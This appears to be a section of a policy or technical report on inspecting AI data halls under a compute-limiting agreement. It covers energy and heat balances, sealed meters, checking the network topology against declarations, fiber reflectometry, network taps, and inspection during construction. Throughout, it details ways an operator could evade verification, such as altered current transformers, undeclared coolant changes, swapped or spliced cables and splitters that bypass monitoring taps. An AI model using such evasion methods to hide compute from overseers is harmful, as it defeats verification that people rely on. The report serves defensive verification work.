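In Schneider Electric's design, water enters the coolant distribution units at 37°C and leaves at 47°C, a rise of 10°C. At that rise, removing 19.5 MW takes 465 kg of water per second. If the concealed room shared this water and the flow stayed constant, the water would warm by 11.9°C instead. The operator could keep the rise at 10°C by pumping 19 percent more water, but a flow meter would show the increase.

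Comparing the heat in the cooling water with the metered electricity can reveal a load that the meters miss. If a hidden generator powers racks in a room connected to the hall's cooling system, the meters do not record that electricity, but the racks' heat still enters the cooling water. More heat than metered electricity would therefore suggest an unmetered power source, while less would suggest that some heat was leaving by an undeclared route. A room with its own generator and its own cooling would not show up in either measurement, and inspectors would have to find it by checking walls, openings and the rest of the site.

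Heat is harder to measure precisely than electricity. Suppose the flow meter is off by 2 percent and each of the two temperature sensors by 0.1°C. At worst, the sensors are wrong in opposite directions and the measured rise is off by 0.2°C, which is 2 percent of a 10°C rise. Together, the errors come to about 4 percent, or 780 kW, enough for six racks. An operator could make this worse by pumping the water twice as fast, because the rise would fall to 5°C and the temperature sensors alone would cause an error of 4 percent.

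Inspectors should also sample the coolant. Vertiv's chillers use water mixed with 30 percent propylene glycol, an antifreeze. This mixture carries several percent less heat per liter than pure water. If an operator declared the mixture but filled the pipes with pure water, inspectors would underestimate the heat. An error of 6 percent would conceal 1.2 MW, or nine racks.

Inspectors also need to measure every water loop. In Schneider Electric's design, liquid removes 87 percent of the heat from the accelerator racks and air removes the rest, which a separate chilled-water system carries away. In the example hall, air would remove 2.5 MW. Inspectors who measured only the liquid loop and accepted the operator's figure for the air could miss 19 racks.

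Cooling equipment ratings, like electrical ratings, are a poor substitute for measurements. Schneider Electric's hall can remove at least 9.05 MW of heat, 22 percent more than its computing load. The same margin in the example hall would be about 4.4 MW, which is more than the concealed room needs.

### From power to computation

An energy balance can show that power is going somewhere undeclared, but not how much computing that power supports, because the energy needed for one calculation depends on the chip's clock speed, the precision of the numbers and even their values. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated the problem on A100s by running pairs of programs that used the same total energy. In each pair, one program did only its declared work, while the other did the same amount of declared work on numbers that needed less energy and used the energy left over for hidden calculations.

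They conclude that even a perfectly trustworthy power meter limits hidden computing only weakly when it is the sole check. The limit is much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and can make assumptions about the hidden work, but there is no ready way to confirm the clock speed. They measured single chips with the chips' built-in sensors, and a meter for a whole building would add further uncertainty.

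Recognizing the type of work may be more practical. Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably be difficult from power use alone if a government was trying to deceive the verifier, but newer experiments are more encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a power cable to one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program that had learned only the patterns of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods containing training, including training disguised in five ways. The sensor detects rapid changes in current but not its steady level, so its readings can't be used to calculate an energy balance.

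A building's main meter records a much more mixed signal. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* needs at least two readings a second and found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, but only in simulated data. In the simulations that included background work, the main training run made up 90 percent of the computing load. Racks in the concealed room would make up only about 16 percent of the accelerator load behind the same meter, so this result does not establish that the detector would detect them.

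### Who controls the meters

All of these calculations are reliable only if the operator has not altered the readings. The meters in Schneider Electric's design report to the operator's own software, where a dishonest operator could change the numbers. Utilities have their own meters, but a government hiding a cluster could order its national utility to help conceal it. In an agreement between rivals, the inspectorate should therefore own, seal and read the meters itself.

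Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident packaging and cameras to protect the meters. Inspectors would read the logs on site while the operator watched, as the IAEA does with some of its instruments, so the meters would not need to transmit anything. The operator could take apart a random sample of meters to confirm that they contained no spying equipment. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would still need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

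The seals have to cover the whole measuring circuit. On a large cable, the meter measures a small copy of the current, produced by a current transformer around the cable, and multiplies it by a fixed ratio. If the meter is set for a ratio of 3,000 to 5 and someone installs a transformer with a ratio of 4,000 to 5, every reading will be 25 percent too low, even though the meter itself is genuine and sealed.

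Inspectors could test for this with a load bank, a set of large electric heaters that engineers use to test power systems. If they connect a 1 MW load bank below the meter and the reading rises by only 750 kW, something is wrong. Schneider Electric's design lists a load bank connection as an option. The inspectorate should bring its own load bank or measure the heaters' power draw separately, since a false rating would invalidate the test.

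The meters should also run continuously. An operator who knew when inspectors were coming could switch off the hidden racks for the day, and the power balance would show no discrepancy. With sealed meters recording all year, the operator would have to leave the racks off permanently or power them in a way that bypassed the meters.

Even accurate meters can mislead inspectors who take their baseline from the operator's own hall. In Kimpson's experiment, a monitor that raised no false alarms on permitted work could still miss hidden training if the operator had run training while the verifier was recording examples of permitted work. A hall's energy balance has the same weakness. If the concealed room is already running when inspectors first measure the losses, they may record 4.6 MW instead of 1 MW, and every later balance will show almost no unexplained power. Before accepting any figure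 as normal, inspectors should calculate the expected losses from the manufacturers' test data and measure the power at both ends of the main cables.

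## Checking the network and its cable runs against the declared topology

An undeclared fiber between two groups of declared racks barely changes the power balance, because the racks were already drawing power without it. The fiber can still violate an agreement that limits how fast the groups may exchange data. To find it, inspectors would compare the declared network topology with the cables in the hall.

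Operators already check their networks and cabling against the declared topology to catch their own mistakes, and they have good software for it. There seems to be no published case of anyone checking the network of an operator who wanted to deceive them, so the inspection steps below are mostly inferences from operators' practice.

### The topology as a graph

The declared topology is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points with lines between some of them. The points are ports, the sockets on switches and network cards, and the lines are cables. A port holds at most one cable, so the topology can be written as a long list of pairs of ports.

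Operators already use planning files that list cables by the ports they connect. In a sample from an NVIDIA manual, one line gives a cable from port 40 of one switch to port 62 of another, and a second line lists the same cable from the other end. Another cable in the sample is listed under only one of its two switches. This omission hardly matters in a manual, but in a declaration it would be a discrepancy that inspectors could find without visiting the data hall.

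On site, inspectors would look for declared pairs that are missing from the hall and for pairs in the hall that nobody declared. A cable plugged into the wrong socket produces one of each.

Comparing only cable totals can miss a forbidden connection. Suppose an agreement allows a fast network within each of two groups of 128 accelerators but only a slow link between the groups. If the operator takes one leaf-to-spine cable from each group and swaps their spine ends, two fast cables now join the groups, but every switch still has the same number of cables.

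*A3* (2020) presents software for locating wiring faults, including such exchanges. It also describes an earlier program that compares the blueprint with the physical network by solving a graph isomorphism problem, which means working out whether two graphs have the same shape without knowing which points correspond. Many switches in a data center network occupy equivalent positions, so it can be unclear which cable is wrong. Even in a network of 64-port switches, the guarantees in *A3* cover fewer than 32 faulty links. An inspectorate could avoid the isomorphism problem by requiring a name and serial number for every device, which would reduce the comparison to matching two lists.

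### How operators check their own wiring

Ethernet devices commonly use the Link Layer Discovery Protocol, in which each device regularly sends its name and port number out of every port. The device at the other end stores what it receives, and software can collect these records to draw the network's graph. *Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google does this when it expands a network. After workers move the cables, often thousands of them, an audit rebuilds the topology from these records and compares it with the plan. The system issues repair tickets for the faulty links, and Google then repeats the audit. One of the paper's examples has 28,056 links, nearly as many as the example hall would have.

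InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, has a discovery command called ibnetdiscover. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes scripts that compare the command's output with an automatically generated list of links. The scripts find missing links, broken links and misplaced cables, and give staff instructions for correcting them. Oracle's *Using the verify-topology Utility* covers a similar program for the company's database machines.

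NVIDIA's *Cable Validation* describes a procedure for new clusters in which staff load the planned topology, install small programs called agents on the switches, and start the comparison. The agents check the links about every 10 seconds. According to NVIDIA, the results show whether a cable goes to the wrong device or to the wrong port on the right device, and they also list extra cables and unknown neighbors. The tool doesn't check the wiring of NVLink, the short connections between GPUs inside a rack, and reports only faults there, such as a dead link.

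Discovery software finds the two ends of a link but not what lies between them. At Google, many links pass through patch panels, which are boards of sockets where workers can join any incoming fiber to any outgoing one with a short jumper cable. A patch panel contains no electronics, so it does not appear in the discovered graph. A link through one consists of three pieces of fiber, and the declaration should list all three. Google puts the panels close together so that workers can rewire the network without walking around the hall, so inspectors could also check a large part of the topology from one spot.

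### How often cables are in the wrong place

Published error rates are scarce, and the only measured one found for this report is second-hand. Telescent's *Value of Fiber Automation for Data Center Expansion* (2023) reports that a large operator found errors in 5 percent of the connections made by two of its most experienced and careful technicians. Telescent sells machines that replace this manual work, so it has a reason to quote a high figure. Zhao and colleagues call rewiring the most error-prone step of an expansion but give no rate. *Jellyfish* (2011) uses 10 percent only as an example, to show that fixing mistakes is cheap. If labor is a tenth of the cost of cabling, and cabling is half the cost of the network, redoing a tenth of the cables costs 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent of the network's cost.

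Sometimes the wiring plan itself is wrong. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model*, last updated in April 2026, describes how the AI company set up a cluster of 4,088 GPUs. The wiring list for the top level of the network contained a design mistake, and following it produced eight separate networks instead of one. An inspector comparing the cluster with that list might have found no discrepancy. Imbue had the connections rewired and then added checks that they matched the new design.

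At Telescent's 5 percent error rate, the example hall would have 1,620 misplaced cables, and an operator could easily pass off a deliberate one as a mistake. But that rate applies before anyone has checked the work, and operators could use their own software to correct most of the mistakes before the declaration became binding. The agreement should set a deadline for explaining or moving any cable still in the wrong place. Mistakes are easy to correct, so an operator who keeps postponing a correction is harder to believe.

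### Why the operator's software is not enough

All of these results come from equipment that the declaring party controls. The operator installs the agents on its own switches and loads the plan that the software checks their reports against. An inspectorate could supply the plan from the declaration, but a dishonest operator could still alter the agents or edit the results.

The operator may not need to alter anything, because a device that does not respond can drop out of the check. NVIDIA's procedure does not validate switches that the software cannot reach. An older version, described in NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure*, works only with managed switches, which staff can log in to over a network. If an agent on a declared switch reports accurately and finds a live cable with no information about the other end, the tool reports an unknown neighbor. This warning is useful,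 but NVIDIA notes that an ordinary fault, such as an unreachable device, can also cause it.

Network discovery software can miss a lot even when everyone is honest. Imbue's network management software at first could not detect its cluster's 320 InfiniBand switches, although the data center's staff confirmed that they were powered on and wired in.

An undeclared server could also use the name of a declared one, because the Link Layer Discovery Protocol does not require proof of identity. The hardware proofs that Aarne describes would make this harder, but only for enrolled equipment. Mogul and Wilkes (2023), in *Physical Deployability Matters*, warn that malicious insiders can add unauthorized network cards or attach devices that copy traffic, and call for continuous auditing of hardware. They write from Google, which wants to catch such insiders, but in an arms-control inspection the inspected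 company might have installed the card itself.

Inspectors can still use the software as a first screen, because any discrepancy in the operator's own results needs an explanation. They can then test the results by having a technician unplug cables. One inspector chooses a port and another stands at its declared far end. When the technician unplugs the cable, the indicator light at the far end should go out, and the software should report a lost link between those two ports. If the light stays on, the cable goes somewhere else.

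Operators would want to limit such tests because a single unreliable connection can slow an entire training run, as Imbue found. Inspectors could run the tests while the hall is shut down for maintenance, provided the switches stay on.

### Counting the ports and cables

Because a device can be absent from the software's results, inspectors also need to count ports and cables by hand. Assume that each of the example hall's 10,800 accelerators has one network port and that the network has three tiers: leaf, spine and core switches. Assume also that it provides full bandwidth, so that all the accelerators can communicate at their maximum rate at once. Each tier then needs as much capacity toward the tier above as toward the one below. With cables of equal speed, the numbers are:

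| Cables | Number | Switch ports they use |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to leaf | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Leaf to spine | 10,800 | 21,600 |
| Spine to core | 10,800 | 21,600 |
| Total | 32,400 | 54,000 |

The 10,800 ports on the accelerators' network cards bring the total to 64,800, two for each cable. The count excludes the connections inside racks.

The hall needs a third tier because two tiers of *k*-port switches can connect at most *k*²/2 accelerators at full bandwidth. The limit is 2,048 for 64-port switches. Even 144-port switches would connect only 10,368, slightly too few for this hall.

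Imbue's cluster, which also has three tiers and full bandwidth, is a good check on the arithmetic. Its 4,088 GPUs should need 12,264 cables, and Imbue reports over 12,000. They should also need 20,440 switch ports, and 320 64-port switches would provide 20,480. Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* estimates that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs can have over 4,000 transceivers, the modules at the ends of optical cables. A two-tier network with one port per GPU would need exactly 4,000. Cisco adds that GPUs can have several links each. With two ports per accelerator, the example hall would have 64,800 cables.

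The real total would be higher because halls have other networks. Imbue used one Ethernet network to move datasets and another to manage the machines. Inspectors shouldn't dismiss these as office wiring, because Imbue thought it was possible to train over Ethernet too, though it would take more work and generally be less reliable.

With 64-port switches, the example hall would need 338 leaf, 338 spine and 169 core switches, which together have 54,080 ports. Only 80 would be empty, and inspectors could seal them all in an afternoon. Practical designs usually leave more room for growth, but if the declaration lists the empty ports, an extra cable is easy to spot.

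Inspectors should count the cables at each switch separately. If they made one mistake per thousand ports, a total across all switches could be off by as many as 65, which is too large an error to detect one extra cable. With a photograph of each switch, they could compare its 64 ports with the declared pattern and have a colleague check the result.

The times in the next table are guesses, but they show the scale of the work:

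| Task | Items | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and count all ports | 845 switches and 150 racks | 3 | 50 |
| Match both ends of every cable | 32,400 cables | 5 | 2,700 |
| Match both ends of a sample | 300 cables | 5 | 25 |
| Follow the whole route of every cable | 32,400 cables | 20 | 10,800 |
| Follow the whole route of a sample | 300 cables | 20 | 100 |

Ten inspectors working 40 hours a week would need almost seven weeks to match every cable and 27 weeks to follow every route. Few operators would tolerate either delay. Mogul and Wilkes point out that five extra minutes for each of 10,000 items adds about a week to an installation.

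Checking a sample of cables is feasible but can miss wrong ones. If all 300 cables in a sample are correct, the hall could still have up to about 320 wrong ones, at 95 percent confidence. Matching a sample of 3,000 to the declared topology would take 250 hours and, if all were correct, would lower that limit to about 32.

Inspectors should pick half their sample of cables from the operator's records and the other half in the hall, by pointing at plugs and asking the operator for the matching records. Sampling only from the records can reveal a false record, but it will never turn up a cable that has no record. Financial auditors check inventory in both directions for the same reason, tracing some book entries to items in the warehouse and some items back to the books.

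Even an accurate port count can miss a substitution. The operator could unplug a declared cable from a switch, leave its other end plugged in so it still looks connected, and use the free port for a fiber to a hidden room. The port count would not change. Inspectors would catch this by following the cable, or with the unplugging test if they happened to choose that port.

### Following the cables through trays and conduits

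Cables run from the racks through open trays overhead or under the floor, or through closed conduits. Inspectors would start at a port and follow the cable to the other end, noting each tray and conduit on the way. NVIDIA advises operators to label cables at both ends and along the run, to use ties whose colors indicate the endpoints, and to bundle related cables. An inspector could follow a bundle as if it were one cable, as long as the same number of cables came out at each end.

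Labels help an honest operator more than they help an inspector, because anyone can print a false one. Inspectors could rely less on labels by counting cables at selected points. If a row has ten racks and its leaf switches stand elsewhere, the tray at the end of the row should contain 720 accelerator cables. A closed conduit should have as many cables coming out as going in, and if it doesn't, inspectors should look for a branch inside.

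Full cable trays make it difficult to check cable runs. CommScope, a cable manufacturer, estimates that AI networks have at least four to eight times as many cables in and between cabinets as earlier networks, while the space for them has hardly grown.

Many of the cables may also be unused. NVIDIA recommends installing spares in advance, and Mogul and Wilkes report that Google seldom removes old cables when it adds new ones, because workers could pull out the wrong cable or damage one nearby. Google instead makes its trays large enough for several generations of cable. The US rules for secure rooms, which require staff to remove unused wires where feasible, would therefore be unpopular in a working data hall. A better rule might let old cables stay but require a cap and a seal on both ends. An operator who could not find the other end of a cable would have to remove the cable or explain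 where it went.

A room scan is little help with any of this. Suppose a tray is 30 cm wide and holds fiber cables 3 mm thick, with gaps that take up 40 percent of the space. Each added cable occupies about 12 square millimeters of the tray's cross-section, including its share of the gaps, and raises the surface by about 0.04 mm on average. Comparison software set to flag changes of 1 cm would flag nothing until the operator had added about 250 cables.

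Even on top of the pile, the extra cable would stick up by only 3 mm. A lower threshold would not help, because a modern scanner's error is already about 1.5 mm at 10 m, and cables shift by more than that whenever a technician works on the tray. Thick copper cables are easier to see. Mogul and Wilkes cite an Amazon figure of 11 mm for a 400-gigabit cable, which would exceed the threshold, but that cable was only 2.5 m long and stayed inside a rack. A scan is least likely to detect the cables that probably lead to a hidden room, which is a good reason to spend the time checking ports instead, where one extra cable fills a socket that would otherwise be empty.

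### Testing a fiber from one end

Inspectors can use an optical time domain reflectometer to measure a cable that runs out of sight through a wall or a crowded conduit. The instrument sends a short pulse of laser light into one end of a fiber and records the light that comes back. The glass scatters a little light along its whole length, so the returning signal fades steadily. A splice, which is a permanent join between two fibers, usually appears as a small, sudden drop in the signal. A connector typically produces a spike, and the far end of the fiber often produces a large one, followed only by noise.

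Inspectors can calculate the distance to a reflection from its delay. Light travels through glass at about 20 cm per nanosecond, so a reflection that returns after 400 nanoseconds has made an 80 m round trip from a point 40 m away. If the declaration lists a 40 m cable and the trace ends at 75 m, inspectors know that the record is wrong. If the trace shows an undeclared splice at 22 m, they know where to open the tray.

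The instrument has limits inside a hall, where many cables are short. A 5-nanosecond pulse is a meter long in the fiber, so two features less than half a meter apart blur together. A bright reflection can also blind the detector for the next meter or more. A technician has to unplug the fiber before the test, and some optical cables have permanently attached transceivers that leave nowhere to connect the instrument. High-speed cables often contain eight fibers, and testing every fiber in 300 such cables would take 2,400 measurements, or 40 hours at one minute each.

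A fiber's length does not show where it ends, either. If a hidden room were 25 m away, the operator could coil 15 m of spare fiber behind the wall to match the declared 40 m. Inspectors should also shine a light into one end and confirm that it comes out at the declared port.

The reflectometer would be more useful for detecting splitters, which divide the light in one fiber between two. With a splitter, an operator could copy data from a declared link into an undeclared room without using another port, and both declared ends would keep working. On the trace, a splitter appears as a loss of light partway along the fiber, often followed by two ends instead of one.

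Ordinary monitoring could miss a splitter. NVIDIA's tool raises an alert when the power sent and received differ by more than 3 decibels. A splitter that diverts half the light reduces the power on the main link by about 3 decibels, right at the limit, but one that diverts a tenth reduces it by less than 0.5. Legitimate equipment can cause a bigger loss than that. Telescent's optical switches, which connect fibers without converting the light to electricity, lose 0.5 to 1 decibel, according to Mogul and Wilkes. Measuring the total loss therefore isn't enough to tell a small splitter from a legitimate switch, but a reflectometer can show where along the fiber the loss occurs.

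Inspectors should probably use the reflectometer only on fibers that enter walls, supposedly dead fibers, and links that leave the hall, because each measurement takes time.

### Links that leave the hall

The declaration would list each outgoing fiber with the port where it starts, the opening through which it leaves, and the room or building where it ends. Inspectors would begin at the openings listed in the penetration schedule and match every fiber there to an entry in the declaration. They would then check again from the ports, because a fiber could leave through an opening they had missed.

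A simple equation connects the two checks:

occupied ports = 2 × cables inside the hall + cables leaving it

If 32,400 cables stay inside the hall and the operator has declared 96 outgoing ones, inspectors should find 64,896 occupied ports, two for each internal cable and one for each outgoing cable. One extra occupied port would suggest an undeclared outgoing cable, and two extra might mean one undeclared cable between two devices in the hall. This calculation assumes that every cable plugs directly into a device, so inspectors would have to leave out the sockets on patch panels and the ends of dead cables.

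Inspectors can test every outgoing fiber with a reflectometer because there are few of them and they are long enough for it to work well. If a fiber is supposed to end in a building 600 m away but the trace stops after 90 m, the fiber may end in a room on the same site or it may be broken, so inspectors should go to where the trace stops.

These checks would not find a hidden cluster that had no connection to the hall's network. It could have its own switches and fiber, or staff could carry data in and out on storage drives. Inspectors would have to find such a cluster by the space, power or cooling it uses.

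### What monitoring devices require of the wiring

The topology matters most if an agreement relies on devices that monitor the network. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such a system. Servers form groups called pods, and each pod's only link to the outside passes through a network tap. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the hash to the verifier, who can later challenge the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure computer system at the data center.

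Cankaya's design requires physical security, with guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that the devices "are wired and installed correctly", though inspectors would not have to examine the inside of every chip. The design also assumes that the operator can communicate with a pod only through the tapped link. A second cable out of the pod would carry traffic that the tap never recorded. Cankaya treats the secure setup of the system as out of scope, and lists how to install the taps securely and power them among the open questions.

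This makes topology checks narrower but stricter. Inspectors need to know every cable that connects the pod to anything outside it. They have to check the whole boundary, not a sample, because a single missed cable defeats the system. Swapping two cables inside the pod doesn't matter for this purpose, so inspectors could mostly ignore the internal wiring.

Dividing the example hall into pods would therefore make it easier to inspect. Cankaya suggests pods of a few hundred accelerators for clusters that run finished models. With five racks per pod, the hall would have 30 pods of 360 accelerators. If the switches had 64 ports, each pod could have its own 12 leaf and 6 spine switches, and would need 720 internal cables but no core switches. The hall's total would fall from 32,400 cables to 21,600. More importantly, if the operator kept each pod's switches beside its racks and left a gap around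 the group, inspectors could look for cables that crossed the gap. Only a few dozen might cross it, compared with the 360 that would run from the pod's spine switches to the core in the original network.

Large training runs don't fit this arrangement, because thousands of accelerators have to exchange data at full speed. For these runs, Cankaya considers a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster internal links. Inspectors would have to check everything that left the hall if they used the boundary. With taps, they would need to know which of the thousands of cables were tapped, so they would again need the full port-to-port list.

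Inspectors would also have to confirm that each tap is on the right fiber. Optical links commonly use separate fibers for sending and receiving, so a tap on only the incoming fiber would record the questions that users send to a model but none of its answers. An inspector could send a known file through the link in each direction and check that the tap produced the expected hashes. This would show that the tap covered that link, but it would not test other links, so inspectors would still have to search for cables across the boundary.

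Optical splitters would be approved equipment, since Cankaya uses them to copy traffic to the taps and to let both sides see what the taps send out. The declaration would have to give each splitter's position, and inspectors would treat any undeclared splitter as a discrepancy. A splitter contains only glass, so both sides can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya also suggests making such parts easy to swap so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

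A technician could bypass a tap by moving a plug seconds after the inspectors leave. Cankaya therefore wants cameras, sensors or guards to monitor the taps' cabling continuously, and random inspections of the splitters and other optical parts. Continuous monitoring is practical for the few cables at a pod's boundary, but an inspectorate would have to rely on repeated visits for the other 21,600 cables in the hall.

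## Inspection during construction and re-verification during operation

Some of what inspectors need to see is visible for only a few days. They can examine an open trench in minutes, but a week later it may be under concrete. Racks and cables stay in view, but staff change them so often that an inspection is soon out of date. An inspectorate therefore has to visit during construction before such work is covered, and keep returning once the hall is running. The IAEA does both at nuclear sites. The schedules and rules below for data halls are inferences from its practice and from ordinary construction.

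### Before the concrete sets

The bottom of the excavation is probably the most valuable thing to see, because an undeclared basement under wet clay is so hard to detect later. Inspectors would measure the depth of the pit and look for shafts or tunnels leading off it. Counting the trucks that carry away the soil would be a poor substitute, because a hidden room would add few truckloads to the total. A basement room for 28 racks takes up about 250 cubic meters, or 25 truckloads of 10 cubic meters each, while digging one meter deep across the whole example hall would take 600 truckloads.

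Builders often run power cables and fiber between buildings in underground duct banks, bundles of plastic pipes encased in concrete. If the drawing shows 23 ducts and the builders lay 24, the extra duct could turn off halfway along and lead to a hidden room, which a single 7 cm cable could power. While the trench is open, inspectors can count the ducts at several points and follow each one around its bends. After the concrete pour, they can see only the ends. They could still push a small radio transmitter through an empty duct and track it from the surface, but only if they knew where the duct began.

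Inspectors need to visit poured walls and floors before the concrete is poured, when the reinforcing steel and the sleeves that keep holes open for pipes and cables are in place. Inner walls with a metal frame are easier to inspect, since one side stays open until workers cover it with wallboard. Inspectors would look inside for conduits and pipes that are not on the drawings.

Photographs of all this are useful only if inspectors can tell later where each one was taken. Surveyors can fix small markers to the columns, and any scan that includes a few of them will line up with scans from other months. An inspector in the finished hall could then look up what is inside a particular wall.

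Builders are used to stopping for inspections. Most American building codes require a local inspector to see the steel, pipes and conduits under a floor slab before the contractor pours the concrete. An agreement could give the inspectorate the same right, so the contractor would have to wait until the inspectorate had recorded the work.

### Keeping up with the builders

Data centers go up much faster than nuclear plants. Builders broke ground on a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and the first buildings were in use by September 2025, about 15 months later. In 2024, xAI got the first stage of Colossus running in only 122 days because it moved into a former appliance factory.

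Nuclear deadlines would be too slow for AI data halls. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires nuclear operators in the European Union to make a preliminary declaration as soon as they have settled the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. A similar 200-day rule, counted back from the day the first accelerators ran, would have required xAI to declare Colossus 78 days before work started. The Commission's inspectors also have up to six months to send their initial observations, which is 40 percent of a 15-month build.

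Inspectors would have to finish the desk review for a data hall within weeks. That may be realistic if operators repeat their designs, because inspectors could review the common design once and then examine only what differs at each site.

A possible timetable for a 15-month build looks like this:

| Months | Work on site | What inspectors would record |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Excavation | Depth and edges of the pit |
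| 2–4 | Foundations, buried pipes and duct banks | Every pipe and duct while it is still visible |
| 4–7 | Frame, floors, outer walls and roof | Number of levels, and every opening in the floors |
| 7–10 | Inner walls, power and cooling equipment | Wall interiors, and the inside of prefabricated modules |
| 10–13 | Cable trays, cables and racks | The empty hall, then each feeder and outgoing fiber |
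| 13–15 | Testing | Energy balance and network topology |

The first full scan should come just before the racks arrive. Half a dozen scanner positions might be enough in an empty hall, compared with 60 once racks block the view.

Monthly or quarterly visits, the IAEA's schedule at Rokkasho, would miss too much here. If a trench stays open for five days and inspectors come on one fixed day a month, they have about a one in six chance of seeing it. Inspectors could ask the contractor to wait for them, but if each of the example hall's 10,800 accelerators earns $2 an hour, a day's delay costs more than $500,000. Keeping two inspectors near the site for a year would probably cost about the same, so it makes sense to station them there from the first excavation until the inner walls are closed.

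The operator may have extra costs of its own, such as the cost of keeping a trench open overnight. Sharing these costs has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the European Commission can reimburse operators for special services to inspectors, at cost and under an agreement signed beforehand.

### Parts that arrive finished

Even inspectors who live at the site can't see work done in factories. The United States had this problem in Moscow, where construction of a new American embassy began in 1979. Soviet contractors cast many of the building's concrete parts at their own plants, with no Americans watching. American officials expected to find and remove any listening devices afterward. By 1985 they had found so many built into the structure that they stopped the work. The building stood unfinished for years. The United States then replaced the top two floors with four new ones, using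 American workers and imported materials, and the building opened in 2000.

In December 1991, Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, gave the American ambassador drawings of the devices. American officials could not be sure the drawings were complete. An inspectorate that receives drawings of a finished data hall would be in much the same position.

The embassy's microphones were harder to find than most of what data hall inspectors would look for, because a microphone is far smaller than a cable that can power 28 racks. But a fiber cast into a concrete wall panel would be nearly as hard to find. Inspectors could visit the yard where workers cast the panels, or have the contractor cast them at the building site. If neither is possible, they could scan each panel with radar while it is still on the ground and they can reach both sides.

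Companies plan to build small modular reactors largely in factories, so nuclear inspectors are preparing for parts made off site. *IAEA Design Information Verification Authorities for Small Modular Reactors*, a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explains why the IAEA may lack the authority to inspect those factories. The IAEA normally checks components at the construction site, before the builders integrate them and inspectors lose access. Its authority to do so applies to "facilities", which the safeguards agreements define by the nuclear material they hold or by certain functions. A factory that makes reactor parts but holds no nuclear material may fall outside that definition. The factory may also be in a state with nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige such states to accept inspections.

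Whitlock, Newton and Lee, writing from inside the IAEA in *Safeguards by design*, expect that sealed reactor cores sold across borders would need design verification in the supplier's country, and that access may require negotiations among several states. Once inspectors had verified a core at the factory, seals could preserve that knowledge during shipping.

How serious the problem is depends on the reactor design. Otto, Donnelly and colleagues, in *Design Information Verification At Small Modular Reactors*, screened the designs closest to deployment and found that most potential issues would not significantly weaken verification. Tightly integrated modules were among the exceptions, because they make essential equipment hard to reach. Otto and colleagues do not consider the difficulties insurmountable, and suggest that states and manufacturers commit to helping with verification when they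 export reactors.

Data center builders also buy power and cooling equipment in prefabricated modules, which are steel frames or containers with the switchgear, transformers or pumps already installed. An agreement that gave inspectors access only to places with AI chips would repeat the nuclear gap, since a factory that makes switchgear modules has no AI chips. The agreement should cover any place where a supplier assembles something on the essential equipment list. It would not bind suppliers in countries outside the agreement, so the operator could either choose a supplier that accepts visits or have inspectors open the modules on arrival.

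Opening modules on arrival is probably good enough for power and cooling. Unlike a reactor core, a switchgear module has doors and removable panels, because electricians need to maintain it. If the example hall had 16 power modules, one for each hall transformer and its switchboard, inspectors would need 16 days to spend a day on each. Opening only four at random would save 12 days but leave a 75 percent chance of missing a single altered module. Inspectors should therefore open them all, then seal any compartment that staff do not expect to use. For parts that they cannot open without damage, such as transformers, they could choose a few at random and compare their weight and electrical measurements with the manufacturer's figures.

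### Halls that already exist

An agreement signed now would apply mostly to halls whose foundations no inspector saw. Converted buildings like Colossus have the same problem. European nuclear rules give operators in a country that joins the EU 30 days to declare existing installations, unless the parties agree on a different period. Data hall operators would probably need longer to survey their cables.

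Most of the checks described so far still work in a finished building. Together, they have a good chance of revealing a large running cluster that shares the hall's power or cooling.

An empty room is harder to find because it draws no power and gives off no heat. If an operator built one before the agreement and left it vacant, inspectors would have to rely on dimensions, and on radar for anything below ground. If the operator later filled the room with racks, the meters could reveal the load, but only if the power or the heat crossed a metered point.

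Old records, such as permit drawings and contractors' photographs, could show what is under the floor, though a dishonest operator would have had time to alter its own copies. Archived satellite images are more trustworthy because the operator does not control them. A pit 12 by 7 meters, the right size for the 28-rack room, would cover about 24 by 14 pixels in an image with 50 cm resolution. The pit would be visible only if a satellite had passed over on a clear day while it was open, and analysts would have to distinguish it from the rest of the foundations.

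Inspectors could also drill through the floor. With holes 7 meters apart in both directions, at least one would hit a 12-by-7-meter room under the hall if the room's walls ran parallel to the building's. The grid would miss a room under the parking lot. The example hall would need 112 holes, and operators would not want that many drilled around running racks, so inspectors might drill only where radar had failed.

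Inspectors will have a better opportunity when the operator refits the hall for new racks. They could then scan the bare floor, lift the panels and watch contractors open the walls. Until then, the inspectorate should record which parts of an older hall it could not verify. Even after a refit, inspectors probably could not rule out ducts buried under the slab or an underground room with its own power and cooling.

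### Ten years of scanning at Onkalo

Onkalo, a repository for spent nuclear fuel about 450 meters down in the Finnish bedrock, is the best example of inspectors following construction and then re-verifying the result. According to Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026), Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, assessed the repository favorably, and the repository's owner, Posiva, was hoping for an operating license. American Nuclear Society's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* reports that Posiva expects to excavate about 100 tunnels, totaling 35 km, over 100 years of operation. Inspectors will therefore have to check new construction next to a working facility, as they would on an AI campus that adds halls while others run.

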